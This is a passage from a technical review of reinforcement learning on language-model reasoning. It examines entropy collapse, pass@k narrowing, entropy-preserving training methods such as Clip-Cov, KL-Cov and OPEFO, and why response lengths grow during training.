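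| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 68.6 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 73.2 | 93.2 | 94.8 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 71.0 | 85.6 | 89.6 |

GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training and still finished with scores of 61.0% and 71.0%. At 3B, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the highest accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored lower. The 7B Clip-Cov run failed late in training, so its score comes from a checkpoint taken before the failure.

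The study used one random seed, one model family and one pass through 8,000 problems. A score on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, so most of the differences at 3B could be noise, and the table doesn't reliably show which objective is best. However, very different entropy curves led to similar accuracies, which is evidence against the formula.

Greedy decoding may hide some of the effect of entropy. If training makes the most likely token at each position even more likely, greedy answers stay the same. Pass@64 depends on the rest of the distribution, and GTPO clearly has the worst pass@64 at both sizes.

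### What a fall in entropy can remove

To explain why entropy is such a poor guide to accuracy, Yu and colleagues split it into parts. Their main result concerns the entropy of whole responses to a question $q$. Let $p$ be the chance that a response is correct. Then

$$H(\text{response}\mid q)=h(p)+(1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}+p\,H_{\text{correct}}$$

The first term, $h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, measures the uncertainty about whether the response will be correct. $H_{\text{wrong}}$ and $H_{\text{correct}}$ measure the variety among wrong and correct responses. The equation is exact if the checking program always gives the same response the same mark.

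Consider an invented question with two correct solutions, one by algebra and one by geometry, and four possible wrong answers. At the start the model succeeds half the time, and it is equally likely to use either method and to make any of the four mistakes. Training could then change it in two ways:

| | Success rate | Uncertainty about success | Variety among wrong responses | Variety among correct responses | Total entropy (nats) |
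|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.347 | 1.733 |
| Fewer mistakes | 77% | 0.539 | 0.319 | 0.534 | 1.392 |
| Geometry abandoned | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 1.386 |

The two middle columns on variety include the weights $1-p$ and $p$. Entropy falls by almost the same amount in both cases, but in one the model has learned to avoid mistakes and kept both methods, while in the other it has lost a method and is no more accurate. Learning can also raise entropy. When a model goes from solving a question 5% of the time to solving it half the time, the uncertainty about success grows from 0.20 to 0.69 nats.

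Real solutions also vary in wording, so the paper further divides the variety among correct responses into differences in strategy and differences in wording within the same strategy. Losing variety in wording may do no harm. The paper puts responses that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning in a separate group.

Researchers have measured only some of these parts. Yu and colleagues compared 12 models and found that wrong responses had higher average token entropy than correct ones in all of them. To check whether hard questions explained the whole difference, they repeated the comparison on 40 to 57 questions per model, using only questions with at least eight correct and eight wrong responses. Wrong responses again had higher entropy in all 12 models, and the confidence interval excluded equality for all but the two GTPO models.

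To measure the diversity of strategies, the paper used a judge model, checked against human labels, to group correct solutions by method. It then computed the effective number of methods, which is the exponential of the entropy over groups. Two equally common methods count as 2, and a 90/10 split counts as 1.38. Every objective reduced this number, with the trained models keeping between 83.7% and 99.9% of it and GTPO keeping the least at both model sizes. Models that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, but this rests on six models at 3B and five at 7B, and the paper calls it exploratory.

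Most of these runs therefore lost a modest amount of variety. Wording could well account for the largest part of the entropy loss, but the study didn't measure its share.

### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

As a model becomes more certain, it might lose the ability to solve some problems that it could once solve with enough attempts. Pass@k at large $k$ measures this directly. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew to tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k$ = 128. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1%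 to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

Average accuracy can rise while pass@256 falls, because accuracy depends on how often a model solves each problem and pass@256 depends mostly on whether it ever does. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy then rises from 11% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

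Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, since faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck is also an unlikely explanation because the same pattern appears in code, where guesses rarely pass all the tests.

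They also tested whether the loss of entropy explains the narrowing. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains at most part of the narrowing. A higher temperature can't restore the token probabilities that led the base model to its rarer solutions.

They concluded that this kind of training makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k declines but dispute that conclusion. With eight rollouts per question, a single success suggests a success rate of around one in eight, and at that rate pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further updates on the question can't improve pass@256, but they keep concentrating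 probability on the solutions the model already favors. A model could therefore learn to solve new problems while its overall pass@256 falls.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Between epochs 5 and 20, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number that it had solved at least once were no longer solved in any of 256 attempts.

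In a second experiment, they updated the model only on questions with no correct response among the eight rollouts. Such a group provides no learning signal under GRPO, so they gave wrong responses a reward of −1, and training consisted entirely of making those responses less likely. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. When they trained only on questions with more correct responses, pass@256 tended to fall further as the number of correct responses increased.

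This is good evidence that the decline comes from how training distributes its updates, at least for one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set. It is harder to tell whether the model gained new abilities. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so some problems counted as unsolvable may only be rarely solved. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, published in 2026, avoids the arbitrary cutoff by defining a model's boundary as the problems it can solve with unlimited sampling. But a language model gives every token some probability, so unless the sampler discards unlikely tokens, unlimited sampling would eventually produce any answer that fits in a response. Two models can therefore be distinguished only at a finite $k$, and the result depends on which $k$ is used.

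Entropy seems to predict this kind of coverage somewhat better than it predicts accuracy. Jin and colleagues found a positive rank correlation between entropy and pass@64 on all five mathematics benchmarks, from 0.13 to 0.59, but a negative one on the coding and instruction-following tests.

### Training on low entropy or random rewards

If falling entropy caused the gains in accuracy, lowering entropy directly should also raise accuracy, even without checking answers. In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues and Gao and colleagues each reported substantial improvements from doing this. Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen's mathematics models improved on MATH500 even when each response was rewarded at random, though several other model families didn't improve as much.

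*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets out three explanations for the gains and then tests some of them. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping favors responses that are already likely, so that even random rewards strengthen what the model knows. Wu and colleagues found signs that Qwen's models had already seen the MATH500 problems, in which case training may only bring back memorized answers. Oertell and colleagues attributed the gains to details of the algorithms and the evaluation, and found no consistent improvement in their own experiments.

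Chen, Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, both with and without clipping. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it, which suggests that lower entropy was not the source of the gains. Clipping also affected at most 0.2% of tokens, so it is an unlikely source of large gains.

The effect of lower entropy depended on the model and the problems. When the training problems were harder ones from past AIME contests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated under random rewards without improving much, while two stronger models improved steadily. One of the two was a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so improvement under random rewards isn't limited to Qwen models. Memorization of test problems doesn't fully explain the gains either, because a smaller Qwen math model that may have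 seen those problems gained little.

Lowering entropy makes a model give its most likely answer even more often. This helps strong models more often than weak ones, because a strong model's most likely answer is more often right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and a single wrong answer 40% of the time. Squaring both probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1, which is one way to lower entropy, raises the right answer to 69%. If the right answer starts at 40%, the same operation cuts it to 31%.

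This explains gains from lower entropy, but not the gains that random rewards produce while entropy rises. In a calculation by Chen, Li and colleagues, random rewards do less damage when most responses are correct, but they also cancel the useful signal completely on average. The calculation could explain why strong models suffer less, but not why they improve. Part of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. A checker that looks for the final answer in a box also rewards the model for putting it there, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute some of the early gains in such training to better presentation of answers.

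### A regularity of one recipe

The formula is best understood as describing one training recipe, in which the model learns from its own responses and nothing keeps entropy from falling. It holds for many models trained this way and can help a team decide whether to continue a run. It isn't a general law, because other recipes reach the same accuracy with far more entropy, and random rewards can raise accuracy whether entropy rises or falls.

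Part of the correlation probably arises because accuracy affects entropy. Wrong responses have higher token entropy than correct ones, so average entropy falls as a model makes fewer mistakes. If correct responses average 0.2 nats per token and wrong ones 0.4, a rise in accuracy from 25% to 75% lowers the average from 0.35 to 0.25, even if neither kind of response becomes more certain. This can't explain a fall to near zero, which requires the model to become more certain in both kinds of response. In that case, reinforcing likely, correct tokens raises accuracy and lowers entropy at the same time.

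The same caution applies to the ceiling. In the runs of Jin and colleagues, standard GRPO with four updates per batch ended at 45.0% with almost no entropy left, just as the formula describes. But the best of the 18 other runs, most of which kept more entropy, reached only 45.7%. If running out of entropy had limited the GRPO run, the runs that kept more entropy should have scored noticeably higher. In that setup, the limit seems to have come from something else, such as the model, the training problems or the length of training.

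## What happens when training is changed to keep entropy up?

If low entropy holds a model back, training methods that keep entropy up should make it more accurate. Researchers have proposed many such methods since 2025, and each one is also a test of that idea. Most of the tests use Qwen models with 4 to 32 billion parameters trained on mathematics, with GRPO as the baseline.

### An entropy bonus

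The oldest method comes from classical reinforcement learning. It adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the training objective, so each update favors uncertainty as well as correct answers.

Cui and colleagues tried four coefficients for an entropy bonus. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 hardly changed entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. At 0.005 entropy held steady, but accuracy was no better than in the other runs. They also tried a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which steadied entropy but lowered accuracy. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, also saw entropy explode when they added an entropy bonus to GRPO.

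The formula for how a logit changes entropy suggests why the coefficient is so hard to set. At a position with two possible tokens, lowering the likelier token's logit raises entropy at a rate of about 0.007 nats per unit when that token has probability 0.999, 0.045 at 0.99, and 0.198 at 0.9. The push from the bonus therefore grows almost thirtyfold as the probability falls from 0.999 to 0.9. A small coefficient may be too weak to start this process, while a large one causes self-reinforcing growth in entropy. The reward pushes the other way, but it gives no signal on questions where every response is correct, and the bonus still acts there.

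Wang and colleagues object that a uniform entropy bonus also adds randomness at positions where the model should be certain. They found that raising entropy at all tokens can lower accuracy, while raising it only at uncertain positions improves accuracy. The harm is plausible because near-certain positions are so numerous. Suppose a response has 800 of them, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrong token. The model gets all 800 right 92% of the time. If the chance of a wrong token rises to 1 in 1,000, that figure drops to 45%, although average entropy at these positions rises by only about 0.007 nats. The real loss would be smaller because a model can recover from some wrong tokens, but the entropy increase that caused it would be barely visible in the logged curve.

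*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (the OPEFO paper) used a coefficient of 0.01 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After about 400 steps, entropy grew out of control and responses became much longer. The best checkpoint still beat plain GRPO on average accuracy over six benchmarks, 47.8% to 45.5%, but its pass@32 on AIME 2024 was 50.1%, against 59.8% for GRPO. The extra entropy evidently didn't give the model more ways to reach a correct answer.

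Adjusting the coefficient automatically can avoid the explosion. Jin and colleagues tested a rule that applies the bonus only while entropy is below a target and keeps raising the coefficient during that time. Average accuracy was 45.4% with the target at the model's starting entropy of 0.366 nats and 43.1% with a target of 0.2 nats, compared with 45.0% for plain GRPO. In separate runs with fixed coefficients, a small positive bonus made the model less overconfident in its answers, and a negative one made it more overconfident.

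### A higher clipping limit

Clip-higher lets the probability of unlikely tokens in correct responses rise more in each round. In the earlier example, it raised the one-round limit for a token at 1% from 1.2% to 1.28%. Neither limit restricted a token at 90%, because the standard limit of 1.2 times the old probability can only restrict tokens below 83%. The small difference for rare tokens compounds over rounds. If a token rises exactly to its limit every round, it takes 13 rounds to go from 1% to 10% under the standard limit and 10 under the raised one.

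The tokens that hit the upper limit in the *DAPO* runs had an average probability below 0.2, so the limit mostly restricts unlikely tokens. Wang and colleagues also report that tokens with large probability ratios tend to occur at high-entropy positions. Clip-higher would then raise entropy where several continuations are reasonable and change little at near-certain positions, which a uniform entropy bonus can't do. The DAPO team kept the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

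Clip-higher's effect on accuracy is modest in DAPO's own tests. The team added its changes to GRPO one at a time on a 32-billion-parameter model and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 after each. Plain GRPO scored 30%, and excluding truncated responses from the loss raised that to 36%. Clip-higher then added 2 points. The remaining changes raised the score to 50%, with dynamic sampling adding 8 of those 12 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 2 points is less than one problem's worth. Clip-higher's gain may also depend on the order of the additions, since this test didn't measure its effect on plain GRPO.

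### Restraining a few tokens

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, the two methods from Cui and colleagues, follow from their result that entropy falls when log-probability and advantage go together. Both methods score each token $y_i$ in a batch:

$$\text{Cov}(y_i)=\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi_\theta}\big)\,\big(A_i-\bar A\big)$$

The bars mark averages over the batch. Clip-Cov randomly picks tokens that score between 1 and 5, up to 2 in every 10,000 tokens of the batch, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring tokens, 2 in 1,000 for a 7B model and 2 in 10,000 for a 32B model, and penalizes moving their probabilities away from those of the sampling policy.

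Once entropy is fairly low, both methods mainly keep rare tokens in wrong responses from becoming rarer still. That fits the earlier finding that penalizing unlikely tokens lowers entropy. For example, suppose the average log-probability in the batch is −0.3, the average advantage is zero, and two of the eight responses in a group are correct. A token with probability 0.01 in a wrong response scores (−4.61 + 0.3) × (−0.58), or about 2.5. A near-certain token in a correct response scores at most 0.3 × 1.73, or 0.52, which is too low for Clip-Cov to select.

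Although KL-Cov affects so few tokens, it kept entropy more than ten times as high as GRPO's after GRPO's had levelled off. Restraining more tokens with Clip-Cov, or using a heavier penalty with KL-Cov, raised entropy further. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

| | 7B, average of seven benchmarks | 32B, average of seven benchmarks | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 | 32B, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
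| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 |

The strongest result in favor of keeping entropy up is KL-Cov's average lead of 6.4 points over GRPO at 32B. On AIME 2024, however, clip-higher alone gained 13.8 points, nearly as much as KL-Cov's 15.0. Clip-higher's average is much lower than KL-Cov's partly because it lost 7 points on MATH500. Cui and colleagues report that clip-higher helped early in training but then became unstable, and accuracy levelled off and declined.

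The published averages differ from the plain means of the seven listed scores by as much as 1.3 points. At 7B, Clip-Cov is slightly ahead of KL-Cov when ranked by plain means, but slightly behind when ranked by the published averages. At 32B, the ranking is the same either way, and KL-Cov's lead over GRPO is about the same. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the instructions for running both methods in a widely used training library, repeats the published averages.

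Other groups restrain different tokens. Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch*, attribute entropy collapse to the model becoming overconfident too early at a few decision points. Their method, SCOPE, scores each token by how its update would redistribute probability and applies a drift penalty to roughly the top 5%, which is 25 to 250 times the share that KL-Cov restrains. They report consistent gains in mathematics across model sizes and architectures, including in training without an external checker.

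Cao and colleagues instead penalize drift at low-entropy positions, with a heavier penalty for tokens that also have high covariance. They also report gains, on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. But their method also orders the training questions from easy to hard, with difficulty measured by how much the model's final answers vary, so we can't credit the improvement to the token penalty alone. Methods that target such different tokens have all reported gains, so these results don't settle which tokens are responsible for the collapse.

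### Reweighting the update

Jin and colleagues found that entropy collapsed most when they trained only on tokens with positive advantages, so they multiply the loss on all such tokens by a weight between 0 and 1. In one version, the weight is 0 for the first half of training, so the model learns only from wrong responses, and then rises to 1. A second version raises the weight from epoch to epoch. A third raises it by 0.05 at each step when entropy is above 0.2 nats and lowers it by 0.05 when entropy is below that.

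The three versions scored 44.9%, 45.1% and 45.7% on average, compared with 45.0% for plain GRPO. They control entropy well, especially the third, which ended at 0.187 nats, but they improve accuracy by at most 0.7 points. A more informative run dropped a small random subset of positive-advantage tokens from each update, regardless of covariance, and scored 44.9%, within 0.1 points of Clip-Cov. However, Clip-Cov kept more entropy and had a higher pass@64 (75.8% against 73.1%).

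Two methods set the weights by estimating how each token's update will change entropy. One is STEER, which uses Hao and colleagues' formula for this change. They argue that earlier remedies are limited because they adjust only one or two of the formula's four factors. They report that STEER prevents entropy collapse and outperforms earlier methods on six mathematics and three coding benchmarks.

On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO) tries to make the estimated rises and falls cancel in every batch. If $U$ is the total estimated rise and $D$ the size of the total estimated fall, it sets

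$$\lambda=\frac{D-U}{D+U}$$

and multiplies entropy-raising updates by $1+\lambda$ and entropy-lowering ones by $1-\lambda$. If $D$ is 3 and $U$ is 1, then $\lambda$ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. Entropy then stays roughly level, as far as the estimates are correct. The OPEFO paper reports average accuracies of 52.4% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 51.9% on Qwen3-4B, the highest of the methods it compares. Pass@64 on AIME 2024 was 68.4%, against 65.6% for GRPO, so the model kept more of its ability to find rare solutions.

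### The same remedies in different hands

In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) independently tested several of these methods as baselines for their own. Like the OPEFO team and Jin and colleagues, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the problems that the DAPO team published. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, relative to each study's own GRPO run (for Jin and colleagues, the run with four updates per batch).

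| | Jin and colleagues | OPEFO paper | Chen, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed entropy bonus | not reported | +2.3 | −1.0 |
| Clip-higher | −1.0 | +4.3 | +2.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.0 | +5.2 | +1.7 |
| KL-Cov | −1.5 | +5.0 | not reported |
| *GRPO accuracy on AIME 2024 (%)* | *31.4* | *26.7* | *24.4* |

The benchmark sets and evaluation settings differ, so only the changes within a column are comparable. Even so, the effects of the same remedies range from slightly harmful to clearly helpful. They did not help in the study whose GRPO run was the strongest on AIME 2024. They helped most in the OPEFO paper, where GRPO made eight updates per batch, so part of their benefit may come from compensating for a poor baseline. On plain Qwen2.5-7B, Chen, Shi and colleagues found that clip-higher gained 1.1 points and Clip-Cov lost 0.7.

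Their own method makes the clipping limits depend on a token's probability. Making the upper limit looser for unlikely tokens and tighter for likely ones raises entropy. Doing the same to the lower limit reduces it. They can therefore schedule entropy over a run, and their best schedule on Qwen2.5-Math-7B first raises it and then lowers it. It scored 4.7 points higher than GRPO on that model, 0.8 higher on Qwen2.5-7B and 3.8 higher on Microsoft's Phi-4-14B. They compared four lengths for the first phase and chose the one with the best validation accuracy.

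High entropy may matter only early in training, while the model is still searching. Jin and colleagues came close to testing this on the same base model with their first reweighting schedule, which also made entropy rise and then fall, but it gained nothing over GRPO. Either the early rise has to come from particular tokens to help, or the clipping schedule's advantage comes from something other than the shape of the entropy curve.

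### Plain training with collapsed entropy

If entropy collapse were what limits accuracy, a simple recipe that lets entropy collapse should do worse than one that prevents it. The OPEFO paper includes such a recipe, but only as a baseline. This GRPO run used one update per batch and no entropy control, and its entropy collapsed. The results for the two models are in percent and include average pass@32 on four benchmarks for the first model.

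| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy | Qwen3-4B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5 | 44.8 | 71.1 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1 | 50.1 | 72.7 |
| Clip-higher | 49.8 | 49.1 | 70.7 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7 | 50.3 | 72.4 |
| KL-Cov | 50.5 | 50.3 | 72.4 |
| OPEFO | 52.4 | 51.9 | 73.9 |

(The paper prints 48.9 and 49.2 for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov on Qwen3-4B, but the individual scores average to 50.3 for both.)

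The two GRPO runs had nearly the same entropy curve, but their accuracy differed by about 5 points. The simple recipe matched clip-higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov on both accuracy and pass@32, which should fall if the model's answers lose variety. It also trained without visible instability and took slightly less time per batch.

This evidence has weaknesses. The one-update runs also used the higher learning rate mentioned earlier, so the number of updates isn't the only difference. For every method, the paper reports scores from the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks, which inflates them all. In a second table, the row for the one-update run repeats the eight-update figures, apparently by mistake. That table includes a run with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.001, which changes each token's weight by only 0.1% and is therefore almost the same as the simple recipe. It scored 49.8%,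 which suggests that the simple recipe's correct score is 50.1% and that OPEFO's real gain over it is about 2 points.

Jin and colleagues didn't see the same improvement from fewer updates. With the learning rate held fixed, GRPO scored 44.1% with one update per batch and 45.0% with four. Still, plain GRPO nearly matched their best run despite its collapsed entropy. Removing clipping entirely, another simplification, gave 45.0% without destabilizing training. Both studies suggest that plain training is adequate for models of this size over runs of this length, but neither shows what would happen in much longer runs.

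### Can entropy take the credit?

Every remedy changes something besides entropy. Clip-higher lets rare tokens in correct responses gain probability faster, which could help the model learn an unusual but correct step regardless of the effect on entropy. KL-Cov adds a penalty, but its objective also omits the usual clipping limits. Reweighting changes the size of the whole update and the balance between learning from right and wrong responses. When one of these methods beats GRPO, the gain may come from the higher entropy, or from another change that raised entropy as a side effect.

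If entropy were the cause, methods that hold it at the same level should give similar accuracy. Four of Jin and colleagues' runs allow a check, since all of them ended between 0.187 and 0.209 nats:

| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 |
| Reweighted positive advantages, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7 |

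The spread of 2.6 points is three quarters of the spread across all 19 training runs. The second most accurate run added an entropy term to the advantage to encourage exploration, but this made entropy collapse slightly worse. Cui and colleagues also saw no relationship between the entropy their methods produced and the model's accuracy.

The case for keeping entropy up is somewhat stronger when results are measured by coverage. In Jin and colleagues' runs, Clip-Cov raised average pass@64 in mathematics from 71.3% to 75.8%. But GRPO with a single update per batch reached 74.4% without any remedy, so most of that gain was available more simply. The benefit also didn't carry over to coding and instruction following, where average pass@64 fell from 55.3% before training to 52.5% with GRPO and 49.3% with clip-higher.

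At 7 billion parameters, these trials give little reason to think that low entropy itself limits accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter result is stronger evidence that it does. KL-Cov gained 6.4 points there, about three times its gain at 7B, and Cui and colleagues suggest this is because a larger model has more unused ability for exploration to uncover. But their GRPO baseline made eight updates per batch, the setting in which GRPO did badly in the OPEFO paper. A 32B run with one update per batch and a suitably tuned learning rate would show how much of the gain remains.

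## Why do responses get longer?

The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero depended only on the correctness of the final answer and the format of the response, yet responses grew longer throughout training. Researchers have since proposed three main explanations, which can all apply to the same run: the training objective may penalize long wrong answers too lightly, longer reasoning may succeed more often, and habits learned on hard questions may spread to easy ones.

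### The growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, plots the average length of responses to the training questions beside accuracy on AIME. Both curves rise, and according to the caption, the model "naturally learns to solve reasoning tasks with more thinking time". The text attributes the growth to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

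At least one external change did matter, since Guo and colleagues themselves attribute the jump at step 8,200 to the doubled cap on response length.

The case for "thinking time" also rests on the content of the longer responses. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek counted ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

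The counts don't establish that conclusion. They are totals, not rates per 1,000 tokens, so longer responses would raise them even if the style of reasoning stayed the same. The spikes in "wait" also began close to the step at which the cap doubled.

Liu and colleagues ran R1-Zero's base model on 500 mathematics questions and found that it already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its reflective responses weren't necessarily more accurate. Training therefore seems to have made an existing behavior more frequent, and more reflection isn't by itself evidence of better reasoning.

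### Dividing by response length

Standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, so it divides a response's advantage by its length. Liu and colleagues argue that this distorts training. The table shows each token's weight when the advantage is −1 for a wrong response and +1 for a correct one.

| | 100-token response | 1,000-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Correct | +0.01 | +0.001 |

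Each token of the long wrong response gets a tenth of the penalty. Because the log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens, the total penalty on the response is also a tenth of what it would be if both responses had the same divisor. Suppose each update lowers the log-probability of the short wrong response by 0.1 and that of the long one by 0.01. If they start out equally common, the long one is about 2.5 times as common after ten updates. Among correct responses, the effect is reversed, and training favors the short ones.

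Because these two pressures oppose each other, the division doesn't lengthen responses in every case. A simplified calculation shows when it does. Treat the responses in one group as the only possible ones, all equally likely and each with its own score. A small update then changes the average length $\bar L$ in proportion to

$$\text{Cov}\!\left(L,\ \frac{A}{L}\right)=-\bar L\cdot\text{mean}\!\left(\frac{A_i}{L_i}\right)$$

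where the right-hand side uses the fact that the advantages in a group average zero. Length rises when $1/L$ is larger on average among wrong responses than among correct ones, which happens when some wrong responses are very short. Take two correct responses of 550 tokens each and two wrong ones of 100 and 1,000. Both kinds average 550 tokens, but the short wrong response takes most of the punishment, so the average length rises. Without the division, the change would depend on $\text{Cov}(L, A)$, which is zero here. If the two 550-token responses were the wrong ones, the division would shorten responses instead.

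Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides each response's loss by a constant instead of by the response's own length. They compared it with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using questions from the MATH dataset. Under both methods, length at first grew along with the reward. After the reward gains slowed, GRPO kept lengthening responses, while Dr. GRPO limited further growth. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong responses much shorter and left accuracy about the same. The contrast was similar on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining.

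So the extra length at the end of the GRPO runs barely improved accuracy. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that the length division alone caused the extra length. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to very hard and very easy questions. It multiplies the advantages by about 3 when one response in eight is correct, and by 2 when four are. If hard questions get longer responses, this weighting could affect length too.

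The bias could also have contributed to the lengthening that other groups had reproduced with PPO. PPO's published objective doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that division in the code of all five open-source PPO implementations they checked.

It is less clear whether the bias affected R1-Zero. The objective that Guo and colleagues published compares the probabilities of whole responses and doesn't divide by length. If the training code matched that formula, something other than this bias must explain the R1-Zero curve.

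Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, blame a broader feature of GRPO, that every token in a response receives the same credit. They call this the primary driver of longer responses, but elsewhere they describe the cause as uniform credit combined with length scaling. The combined explanation is more convincing, because Dr. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, yet it largely avoided the runaway growth. Uniform credit does reinforce useless sentences in a correct response along with the useful ones, but it does so in short responses as well as long ones.

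### Longer responses that are right more often

Even an unbiased objective will lengthen responses if the longer ones are correct more often. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) built a task in which they could control this advantage. The model receives a string of bits, each +1 or −1, and has to output their product, known as the parity. Short solutions in the training text contain only the answer, while long ones include every intermediate product from multiplying the bits one at a time. A fraction $p$ of the solutions are long.

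Small transformers quickly learned the long solutions, in which each step takes a single multiplication. They didn't learn to produce the answer to a 50-bit problem in one step, so their short solutions were guesses that were right half the time. They wrote a long solution with probability $p$, matching the mixture in the text, so their accuracy when sampling was $p+(1-p)/2$, or 62.5% when $p$ was 0.25.

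Now suppose training keeps only the correct responses and fits the model to them. The model produces a correct long response with probability $p$ and a correct short one with probability $(1-p)/2$. The share of long responses after one round is

$$p'=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

which doubles the odds of a long response. If 5% of responses are long at the start, the odds are 1 to 19. They rise to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 to 19, so after four rounds 46% of responses are long.

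The model's greedy answers switch abruptly from short to long during training. The first bit is always the most likely first token, because every long solution begins by copying it and half of the short guesses match it by chance. The model then continues with a long solution only if continuing is more likely than stopping, which requires $2p/(1+p)$ to exceed one half, or $p$ to exceed one third.

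The experiments matched this arithmetic closely. With 50 bits and $p$ at 0.25, greedy accuracy was still at chance after nearly 13 million training examples. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100% with a tiny fraction of that many examples, while response length grew from 1 token to 50. Three algorithms gave this result, although one was unstable in some settings. Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that, for a simplified linear model, the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of $(1-p)/p$. The proof involves no division by length, so responses can lengthen even without any bias in the objective.

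In the experiments, responses could get longer without the model solving the task when reinforcement learning began before the model had learned the long solutions well enough.

Tests on more realistic problems gave similar but less clean results. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, with the working removed from 95% of the solutions, and then applied GRPO. The model mostly gave short answers at first, but it soon wrote out its working and matched the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on complete solutions. Accuracy and length then kept rising, and the late responses no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suspect that the model was drawing on its original pretraining by then, but the parity model doesn't cover this later stage.

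The argument still works for ordinary reasoning tasks, where long responses are sometimes wrong and short ones aren't just guesses. If long responses to a question succeed at a rate $a$ and short ones at a rate $b$, each round multiplies the odds of a long response by $a/b$. With rates of 60% and 50%, the odds grow by a factor of 1.2 each round, and long responses go from 10% of the total to more than half in 13 rounds. If long responses succeed less often than short ones, responses get shorter.

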